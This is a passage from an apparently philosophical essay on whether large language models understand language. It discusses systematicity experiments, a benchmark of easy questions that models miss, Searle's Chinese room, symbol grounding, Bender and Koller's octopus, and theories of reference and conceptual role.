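A different argument of Chomsky's, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus argument, survives. To turn "The boy who is hungry is waiting" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the boy who is hungry waiting?" But a child who has heard only simple questions such as "Is the boy waiting?" could equally well infer the rule "move the first 'is'", which would produce "Is the boy who hungry is waiting?" Chomsky argues that the speech children hear is compatible with many grammars, and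 that the right one is not obviously the simplest. Yet children reliably learn it without being corrected and without making the mistakes that the other grammars would lead to. He concludes that children must be born with constraints specific to language.

LLMs don't refute this argument, because they learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, and they get those words as text and computer code. Their success shows that grammar can be learned from enough text, but not whether it could be learned from a few years of talk at home. Researchers have begun experiments that could bear on the argument. They train small models on amounts of language closer to a child's, and leave out certain constructions to see whether a model can work them out from indirect evidence.

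LLMs need far more text than children do to learn a language, but this matters less for the question of whether they understand it. Someone who learns Finnish from ten thousand books still knows Finnish, even if Finnish children need far less.

### Combining words systematically

A system might get verbs right and still misidentify who did what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks is about the ability to recombine familiar words, which they called systematicity.

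Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set out the reasoning. A classical symbolic system, meaning one that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules, would represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" with a formula such as

introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire)

The formula introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire) contains a separate symbol for the relation and for each of the three people. A system that can build it can ordinarily build introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann), because both use the same parts. It can also replace "Ann" with "someone" and infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire. In a neural network, a pattern of activity spread over many units might stand for the whole sentence, with no part standing for Ann. So a network could in principle understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". No human mind is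 like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind should explain why.

This led them to a dilemma, which *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) calls the compositionality challenge. If neural networks cannot combine meanings systematically, they are bad models of human thought. If they can, they are only implementing a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a program, and the symbolic theory provides the explanation.

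Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing a theory of the human mind, not arguing that machines cannot understand language. They thought a symbolic machine could be systematic, and they allowed that a neural network might be too if it implemented one. So their dilemma is a barrier for LLMs only if LLMs fail to combine meanings.

It is hard to use ordinary sentences to test whether an LLM can handle new combinations of words and structures, because it has probably seen almost every construction in English. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial data sets and leave certain combinations out of the training data. Standard transformers are almost perfect when the test puts a familiar word in a new position. In 2022 they still failed almost completely when the test called for new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training ("the cup on the table in the kitchen of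 the house"). Later researchers traced some of these failures to accidental features of the notation in which the networks had to answer, and performance improved significantly once they removed those features.

#### Lake and Baroni's experiment

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had trained a network to be as systematic as people. They used tiny invented languages whose words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "kiki" a green one. If "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green ones.

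The answer is three green discs, because "blicket" means "three times". The network's examples never combined "kiki" with another word, so it had to infer what "blicket" does and apply that to "kiki". Each language had four words for colours and three for operations. Other operations swapped the discs on either side of a word or put one colour around another.

Lake and Baroni's main idea was to train the network on a long series of randomly generated languages, so that the meanings of the words kept changing. Each training item put all the examples and the question into one string, and the network had to produce the discs. Memorising what "blicket" meant would have been useless, because it meant something else in the next language. The network could only do well by learning how to get the meanings from the examples. Lake and Baroni then tested it on new languages and gave the same puzzles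 to people with no special training. The network was as accurate as the people and made similar kinds of mistakes.

Critics soon questioned this result. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow set-up. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network has trouble with rules only slightly different from those in its training. Operations in the training languages all produced between two and eight discs, so the training set included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". A person who understands "five times" has no difficulty with "nine times". Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that the network's answers depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as which arbitrary word goes with which meaning, and that it was inconsistent on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

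These failures seriously weaken the claim that the network is systematic in the way people are. We can learn much less from them about LLMs, because Lake and Baroni's network was trained only on disc puzzles.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also raise an objection that no test result could answer. If some minds had a language with only four sentences, "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b", a network could store the four as a list, without dividing them into parts, and behave perfectly. But the list wouldn't explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences and none has just three. A theory with separate symbols for a, b and "sees" would explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn always wanted such an explanation, and that Lake and Baroni offered only evidence about behaviour.

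That may be right as history, and it matters if we want to know how the human mind works. But functional understanding is judged by behaviour, so a network that handles every new combination correctly has it, whether or not we can prove that the network had to handle them correctly.

#### Who did what to whom

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of pairs of sentences in four LLMs. People judge two sentences to be more alike when the same person does the same thing to the same person in both. In the LLMs, overall similarity depended on the sentences' grammar and not on who did what. But some attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism, reliably encoded who was acting and who was acted upon, whatever the grammar. This information had less influence on the LLMs' overall representations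 than it does in people.

Millière and Buckner describe a possible mechanism. If a text says that Ann lives in Lima and Bob lives in Oslo, a model has to keep track of which city goes with which person to answer "Where does Bob live?" Researchers found that LLMs can do this by adding one vector to the representations of both "Ann" and "Lima", and a different vector to those of "Bob" and "Oslo". The shared vector marks which person and city belong together. In another experiment, a transformer trained on artificial data learned to use its vectors as a memory with addresses. This let it look up the current value of a variable, a basic operation in symbolic computing.

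Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether this means an LLM is really a symbolic system. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could well say that it does, and claim the second half of the dilemma. But they would then be conceding that the network combines meanings, which is all that someone asking about functional understanding needs.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The strongest LLMs still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, 228 of them text-only and the rest with an image. One shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and kept those that at least three out of four people could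 answer without tools. They then added three close variants of each, with different names or a different layout but the same task, to make 136 families of four questions.

The researchers tested 18 models, most of them newer than the ones they had used to choose the questions. The best five gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in all. On this measure the best five averaged 86 per cent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 per cent.

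Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 is a demanding standard. A system with an independent 98 per cent chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 72 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). The people who checked the original questions were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the ones that made it into the test. At that rate, with independent errors, they would get 16 in a row about 21 per cent of the time. Real people's errors aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but nobody measured it. The test shows that models are unreliable compared with what we expect of a calculator, but not that they are unreliable compared with people.

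About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position or direction in an image, or miscounted objects. An LLM classified the errors, so the shares are approximate, but a second LLM produced almost the same figure. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. More reasoning hardly helps with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning level from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual questions.

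Most of these errors are not evidence against an understanding of language, because someone who counts five mugs where there are four has understood the question but not seen the mugs correctly. The nine best models had consistency scores of 83 to 97 per cent on families of text-only questions and 64 to 89 per cent on families with images.

Models and people also have different weaknesses. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' worst tasks, though people found them easy.

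Most of the remaining errors look like lapses rather than signs that the models lack some ability. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a family of four questions, it usually missed only one and got the other three right on every try. But different models often missed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three, so those failures come from something in the variant and not from chance.

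The errors that bear most directly on understanding language are those where a model answers a familiar question instead of the one asked. Given a well-known riddle with a crucial detail changed, it may give the textbook answer to the original, like a system that keeps explaining the pun in the banker joke after someone has removed it. Errors of this kind, together with accepting a false assumption in the question, accounted for 8 per cent of the wrong answers, or roughly 440 of nearly 59,000 answers in total, although only some of the questions contained such a trap. People make these mistakes too. When one of the candidate questions asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

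## The Chinese room and the demand for consciousness

Searle held that running a program could never be enough to make a machine understand, however well it did on such tests. He was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s, which could answer questions about things a story left unsaid. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned and stormed out without paying, Schank's program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called their view strong AI. It holds that a computer with the right program has a mind, because having a mind is nothing more than running such a program. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

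In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing a computer's job himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third, with rules for handing back certain characters in response. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well, but he understands only the English. Since he is doing everything the computer does, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

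### The argument in four steps

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, laid out the reasoning as premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to the symbols' shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Form alone is not content, and it is not sufficient for content.
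4. So no program is sufficient, by itself, for a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to support premise 3, since the man has all the symbols and the rules for manipulating them but does not learn from these what the symbols mean.

Searle denied only that a program would produce a mind in anything that ran it, even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. He pointed out that a simulation of digestion doesn't digest pizza, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of thought. This conclusion is narrower than many people assume. Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have minds, and he called it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking system artificially.

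In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but thought the argument begged the question. AI researchers were trying to find out whether symbol manipulation, organised in the right way, could produce content, and premise 3 is simply that it can't. To show how little the room proves, they imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down, which produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic concludes that such waves could never be light. The critic is wrong, because the magnet is moving about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light.

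Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no effect beyond determining the program's next step. He also argued that formal symbols have no meaning of their own. The man in the room could decide to treat the characters as chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. Searle regarded premise 3 as a truth of logic that needed little defence.

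But people talk to a running computer, which is a physical system with many effects, and not to a program considered purely as symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could reply that a cake also needs flour, and that according to strong AI the ingredients don't matter. That is a good answer to strong AI, but it leaves open whether some real computers, running programs and connected to the world in certain ways, have states with content.

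### Three replies and where they stand

#### The whole system understands

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the baskets of characters and the scratch paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle added that if taking in information, processing it and producing output were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

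His critics replied that memorising the rules might put a second mind in the man's head. The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and they would express opinions that he doesn't hold. If the answers belong to anyone, they belong to someone other than Searle, so we can't infer from his ignorance of Chinese whether that someone understands it.

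This is a good objection to the way Searle argues, because "I don't understand" doesn't imply "nothing in me understands". But it gives no reason to believe in the second mind. The only evidence for one is the good answers, and Searle's question was whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

#### A robot would understand

According to the robot reply, a computer sealed in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but it could if it controlled a robot that saw hamburgers through a camera and picked them up. Searle argued that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that he wouldn't know they came from a camera or that some of the symbols he handed back moved the robot's arms.

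Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about programs on their own but found his answer to the robot reply inadequate. A man inside the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the things they stand for, but that doesn't show that every link is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. The robot reply has held up best as an account of how a machine could mean something, but it doesn't defend strong AI, because anyone who gives it has already accepted that the program isn't enough.

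#### A simulated brain would understand

Searle considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He replaced the rule book with a huge arrangement of water pipes, one for each connection between neurons, and had the man open and close the valves. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he thought it absurd to suppose that the two together do.

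This is Searle's weakest answer. In the original story he could report that he didn't understand, but here he relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand. Zenon Pylyshyn described a case that brings out the opposite feeling. Surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person keeps talking as before, but if Searle is right, they may at some point stop meaning anything by what they say. Searle could say that the chips might have the same power to produce meaning as brain cells, but he never said what that power is, so nobody could check whether the chips have it.

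### What large language models change

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because a program that could pass the Turing test was so far off as to be science fiction. LLMs have made that complaint obsolete. They also work very differently from Schank's programs, and some people think the difference refutes Searle.

Robert Wright argues in the Nonzero essay that LLMs connect words to meanings, which Searle's rule book did not do. He asks the reader to imagine a graph of animals with lethality on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). An LLM learns a similar map with thousands of dimensions, in which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". A word's vector gives its position on the map, and Wright thinks it does much the same job as a person's knowledge that tigers are fast, striped and dangerous. Searle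 had said that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", or form without content. Wright concludes that this is no longer true and that the Chinese room argument is dead.

But the man in the room could run an LLM too. The network's calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, which he could do on paper. To produce a token, GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion parameters. At one operation a second, the man would take about 11,000 years per token. He would work through the vector for "tiger" without learning that it had anything to do with tigers, because he would see only columns of numbers, without the labels "lethality" and "speed" that Wright gave his axes. Searle gave much the same answer to the neural networks of 1990. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit, and pointed out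 that one person could do all their calculations in sequence.

Wright assumes that Searle's rule book only converts one string of characters into another, with no map of meanings in between. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) makes a similar assumption. It agrees with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but only because it takes the rule book to be too primitive to model the language. But Searle allowed the man "any formal program you like", so the rule book could contain the weights of an LLM.

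The learned vectors weaken Searle's point that the same symbols could be interpreted as being about chess or the stock market. A few characters can easily be treated as chess moves, but a simple scheme that turned millions of an LLM's answers about tigers, mortgages and chess into sensible stock market predictions would be very hard to find, because the relations between the words would no longer fit. The structure inside an LLM may therefore favour some interpretations over others. Searle could still say that symbols can fit the facts about tigers without being about tigers.

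Wright's better argument is about images. Someone can now point a phone at an apple and ask a model what it is and which desserts they could make with it. Wright says that such a model would recognize a real apple. This is a version of the robot reply in which the machine receives images but can't handle objects. Searle would answer that the picture reaches the network as more numbers, and Fodor's objection to that answer applies here too. So Wright may be right that some LLMs have semantic understanding, but if they have it because of their connection to objects such as apples, Searle's conclusion about programs on their own still stands.

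No test of ability can count against any of the three premises. The first is about what a program is, the second is about people, and the third is that form is not enough, however good the results. A convincing theory of what makes a word or an internal state be about something could undermine the third premise, if it implied that the right formal organisation was enough.

The same point counts against citing Searle when an LLM makes a silly mistake, because if even perfect answers are no evidence of understanding in his sense, mistakes are no evidence that it is missing. His argument also gives no reason to expect machines to fail at any task. If it is sound, it rules out getting semantic understanding from a program alone, but it does not rule out functional understanding or anything else we measure by results.

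### Does understanding require experience?

Searle's 1980 paper is about intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something, and hardly mentions consciousness. By 2010 he described the Chinese room as a demonstration that a program isn't sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality", and he held that a state can be about something only if it could become conscious. Daniel Dennett thought that Searle had treated two separate questions as one: whether form can give rise to meaning, and whether it can give rise to awareness of meaning.

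Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues that intrinsic meaning "plausibly requires" consciousness. He accepts that cameras, robot bodies and human feedback can help a system use words correctly. But he thinks they only add data, which mean nothing to a system that doesn't experience what they describe. An LLM may be trained on every fact about apples, but it has never tasted one. In Masi's view, even abstract words such as "justice" are meaningful to us because grasping them feels like something.

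Some of Masi's evidence comes from children who had been blind from birth until doctors in India treated them at ages 8 to 17. When the children could first see, they had trouble recognising by sight objects that they knew by touch, though they improved within days. Masi takes this to show that meaning comes from connecting different kinds of experience. But the children were already having visual experiences when they had this trouble, and they lacked knowledge of which sights went with which objects. Their case shows that experience isn't enough for understanding, but it leaves open whether understanding needs experience.

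Masi discusses two kinds of case that seem to count against him. People who are born blind learn what colour words mean, and he answers that their other senses give them an indirect grasp. That may be so, but it concedes that someone can understand "red" without ever having experienced red. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain often correctly identify objects that they say they can't see. Masi suggests that they may be conscious of the objects in a way that they can't report. If we allow experiences that nobody can report, however, we can no longer be sure that an LLM has none. (Its own reports are no help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's author asked ChatGPT whether it understood English, and it answered yes. Asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that it didn't truly understand.)

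Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi take the opposite view. They distinguish meaning as a structure, a web of relations between concepts, from the experience of that structure. For example, when Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical idea of a group, many facts about groups followed that no one had yet thought of. They argue that a system understands if it is sensitive to such structures, whether or not it experiences them. They compare understanding to dancing, which people can do well while hardly aware of their movements and a robot can do with no awareness at all.

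The group example shows that a meaning can exist without anyone experiencing it. But a textbook on group theory contains much of the same structure and understands nothing, so their argument has to depend on "sensitivity". The comparison with dancing will persuade only someone who already thinks that understanding is something a system does. Masi could reply that understanding is more like pain, and that a robot that winces perfectly may still feel nothing.

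### An interpreter whose mind is elsewhere

An interpreter in the seventh hour of a banking conference might be translating English speeches into German while thinking about dinner. When the speaker says that the central bank has cut interest, she says "Zinsen", the German word for interest on money. A minute later the speaker says that the public has shown little interest, and she says "Interesse". She notices neither choice and has no feeling of understanding either sentence. If the speaker then jokes about the banker who lost interest, she may explain the joke to her listeners before it strikes her as one, because no single German word covers both meanings.

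She had functional understanding of the sentences, because she chose the right words according to the sense, in cases she had never met before. But she lacked the experience of understanding them. Many people would still hesitate to say that she understood the speech, especially if she couldn't say afterwards what the bank had done. If she could also summarise the speech, answer questions about it and point out that the speaker had contradicted himself, most people would agree that she had followed it. These are all further abilities, and none of them requires her to have had any particular feeling at the time.

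Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, borrows Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of the mind at once. If the interpreter can translate a sentence but can't report it, she lacks access consciousness of it, because the information has reached her speech but not much else. Masley argues that understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends on access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

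The interpreter's case shows that a person can use a sentence successfully without an experience of grasping it each time. It doesn't prove that a being with no experience at all could understand, because she may have been dimly aware of the words and she learned both languages while wide awake.

A person can also have the experience of understanding something without understanding it. A tourist in Germany who sees "Gift" on a bottle may feel certain that it means a present, when it means poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, while having the experience of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If understanding the question were only a matter of experience, this person would have understood a different question from the one they answered.

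Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that consciousness alone wouldn't give an LLM understanding. In his example, a person copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. The man in Searle's Chinese room is also conscious throughout, yet doesn't understand Chinese. Evidence that LLMs had experiences would therefore not settle whether they understand what they write. Masi can accept this because he thinks understanding requires an experience of the meaning, and the copier experiences only the shapes and drawing them.

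Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks commitment. In his view, to mean something, a system must have beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself, and it must be able, in principle, to recognise its own mistakes. He argues that LLMs have no such commitments because they optimise probabilities rather than truth. This argument relies too heavily on how developers train them. An LLM agent that runs a program's tests, finds that its repair has failed and tries another is correcting its own mistake in the ordinary sense. Krzanowski could say that the failure is a mistake only for the person who wanted the program repaired. His objection would then be about whether anything matters to the model, and no longer about consciousness or what the model can do.

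## Can words get their meaning from text alone?

Semantic understanding requires words that are about things. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for whatever connects a word to the things it is about. People seem to ground many words by dealing with the things those words stand for, but an LLM trained only on text has never encountered an apple, even though it has processed millions of sentences about them.

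### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. An adult who already speaks English might just manage it by guessing which patterns of signs fit things they know about, as scholars have done to decipher dead languages. A learner with no first language would find it much harder, because the entry for "horse" would lead only to other entries, such as "animal" and "mane", and those would lead only to more entries.

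Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that a few basic words must connect directly to things, through the learner's ability to recognise those things by their look, sound or feel. The learner can then get the meanings of other words from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from "a horse with stripes", and will recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

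Millière and Buckner explain that a text-only LLM appears to be in the same position as the learner with no first language. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which without connecting any of them to anything outside the text.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this into an argument about language models in 2020:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, above all to what a speaker wants to communicate with it.
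2. The text that a language model trains on contains only form, which means the marks, sounds or bytes that people use to express themselves.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between form and something else from form alone.
4. So a language model that trains only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never encountered what A and B write about, but it is good at spotting patterns and listens for as long as it likes. Eventually it cuts B off and answers A itself. One day A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. Another day an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller expected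 the octopus to fail at this point, or to fall back on vague remarks that would fit almost any message.

Searle assumed that the man in his room could give perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller thought that a learner restricted to form would eventually reveal through its answers that it didn't understand. Michael (2020) points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* that this claim makes their argument partly a prediction.

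#### What they predicted

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, prompts about the bear and simple sums such as "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 produced no coherent advice and got the sums wrong or didn't answer them. Bender and Koller also made a more specific prediction, writing that simple arithmetic was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

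The specific prediction was wrong. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the same kinds of prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 got the sums right, and it gave reasonable advice about the bear once Branwen had worked on the wording of the prompt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models on simple addition and subtraction, and they scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent. These models had only been pretrained, so their success can't be due to later training in arithmetic or in following instructions.

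Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, thinks that Bender and Koller underestimated what a learner can infer if it prefers simple theories to complicated ones. A huge number of theories fit any collection of messages, but the simplest way to predict the answers to thousands of different sums is to add. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to the early astronomers, who did not know why the lights in the sky moved as they did but eventually arrived at the right theory.

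The comparison works better for arithmetic than for words like "coconut". Astronomers could look at the sky and choose what to observe next. The octopus can find a pattern in the use of "coconut", but it can't look at anything to learn what the pattern is about. Numbers may be different because there is arguably nothing more to the number eight than its relations to other numbers, and text is full of those relations. If we accept that view of numbers, the models' success at arithmetic refutes premise 3 as a claim about every kind of word, but doesn't refute it for words like "bear".

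The general prediction, that some test would expose the learner, is much harder to refute, because however many tests a model passes, there might be a more sensitive one. Bender has said that she meant the story to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and so from a language model's, rather than whether the octopus could fool A. Michael defends her on this point, arguing that a model that recalls a park service's advice on bears hasn't shown that it can anticipate what a frightened person needs or devise something new. But the bear and the sums were supposed to make the prediction believable, and current chatbots handle both. That leaves the argument's claim about meaning, which its critics attack in three ways.

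### Borrowed reference

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how people can refer to someone they have never met, such as Napoleon. Somebody gives a thing its name in an initial "baptism", other people pick the name up from them, and the chain continues to the present. What a speaker knows about the thing matters very little. Kripke gave the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people believe only that Peano discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Kripke said that Richard Dedekind was the real discoverer. When these people say "Peano discovered the axioms", they are saying something false about Peano, not something true about Dedekind.

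Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this theory to LLMs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises them as arguing that each string of characters in an LLM's training text has a history of people using it to refer to things. When an LLM outputs "Peano", the word comes from writers who referred to Peano, so the LLM's word can refer to him too, if the LLM counts as a member of the community that uses the name. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "bear" would refer to bears even if the octopus had no idea what a bear was.

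#### Does the speaker need an intention?

The best objection comes from Kripke's own account, which requires people who pick up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. It is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything, and if it can't, it may never have joined the chain.

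Millière and Buckner describe several answers. Steffen Koch argues that LLMs don't need the intention Kripke requires, because developers build them to reproduce patterns in past usage. This keeps the reference of a name constant, which was the purpose of Kripke's requirement. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough, because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and young children use names competently without any plan to match other people's usage. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare LLMs to cultural technologies such as libraries. Their view, bibliotechnism, is that an LLM's output has meaning only by inheriting it from the people who wrote the training text.

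Pepp gives the simplest answer, and it seems right that the words "Napoleon died on Saint Helena" are about Napoleon whether a historian or an LLM produced them. But if mechanical repetition is enough for reference, then a photocopied page refers to Napoleon too, and so do the replies of Blockhead, which stores conversations and understands nothing. Borrowed reference can make an LLM's sentences true or false, but it can't by itself show that the LLM has any internal state about Napoleon.

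Rhee similarly objects that a chain of usage explains how "Paris" came to be connected with a city, but not how an LLM distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. That takes a set of descriptions, inferences and corrections associated with each city, which Rhee calls a referential profile. Rhee thinks training converts the traces of such profiles in human writing into numerical relations inside the model. The result is a kind of reference, but it depends entirely on people who have dealt with the world.

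#### New names

Lederman and Mahowald found a case that their own theory doesn't easily explain. An LLM asked to draw a creature out of keyboard characters and invent names for its parts may call one part a "snorvel" and keep using the word consistently. Nobody in the training data used "snorvel" to refer to anything, so the LLM has no reference to borrow.

They respond that LLMs may have intentions after all, if attributing intentions to them is the most workable explanation of their behavior. Pepp suggests that an LLM might have a more primitive ability, one that doesn't require language, to have a particular object in mind by processing its inputs and what it has already produced. Someone who wants to avoid both answers could say that the name refers to nothing until a user reads it and starts using it.

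That last answer is less convincing for agents. An agent writing a program may create a file, give it a new name, and use that name an hour later to open and change the file. The name picks out the right file at every step, even if no person ever reads it. The harness connects the name to the file, so this supports saying that the whole agent, rather than the network alone, refers to the file.

### Meaning as a place in a web

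Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role in relation to other concepts, not from what it refers to. They point out that "justice" has no clear object in the world to refer to, and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both are meaningful. Understanding "perpetual motion machine" means knowing, for example, that such a machine would run for ever without fuel and would violate the laws of physics. People reveal these relations whenever they write, so text is a good place to learn them. Ned Block, the inventor of Blockhead, developed a theory of this kind in the 1980s, called conceptual role semantics.

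The computer scientist Christopher Manning made a similar case in 2022 with the example of a shehnai. Someone who has held one has some idea of the word's meaning, and would have a richer idea after hearing one played. But someone who has only read that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also has some idea, because they can connect the word with India, reeds and music. Manning concluded that understanding meaning consists of understanding networks of connections between linguistic forms, and that language models therefore learn meanings.

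Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, replies that Manning has described a person who already knows what India and oboes are. This is Harnad's first learner, who has another language to start from. An LLM has only what Durt calls co-text, the other words around a word. A person who knew "shehnai" only through its relations to other words, none of which they understood, wouldn't understand it. Durt's reply shows that Manning's example can't settle the question. But Durt then concludes that a machine that only processes numbers can't learn what they represent, which repeats Searle's premise. Durt also accepts that co-text makes up remarkably well for the missing context, because people produced it while using language in the world.

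#### Two worlds with the same books

A more serious objection is that a word's role doesn't determine what would make sentences containing it true. Suppose there were a world that was the exact mirror image of ours. People there would have their hearts on what we call the right side, but they would call that side "left". Their books would therefore match ours word for word, including the statements that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand. An LLM trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours, and "left" would have the same role in both. Yet the word would stand for opposite sides in the two worlds, so something besides its role must determine which side it stands for.

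Defenders of conceptual roles could use Mandelkern and Linzen's account to supply the missing reference. An LLM trained on our books would mean what we mean by "left" because it got the word from us. The two replies fit together well, since a chain of usage supplies reference, a conceptual role supplies organisation, and neither can supply both. But the LLM's reference would still be only inherited, so the combination won't satisfy anyone who found inherited reference inadequate.

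Millière and Buckner list further problems. If every connection contributes to meaning, as holism claims, then learning one new fact about tomatoes slightly changes the meaning of every word a person knows. This problem affects people as much as LLMs. A problem specific to LLMs is that Block's theory was about inferences and causes, whereas next-token prediction picks up statistical associations. "Barking" often appears near "dog", but "this is a dog" doesn't imply "it is barking". Experiments are needed to determine whether an LLM's internal states support inferences or only associations. Block also required concepts to mediate between what a system senses and what it does, but a text-only LLM has no senses and can act only by producing text.

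### What training selects for

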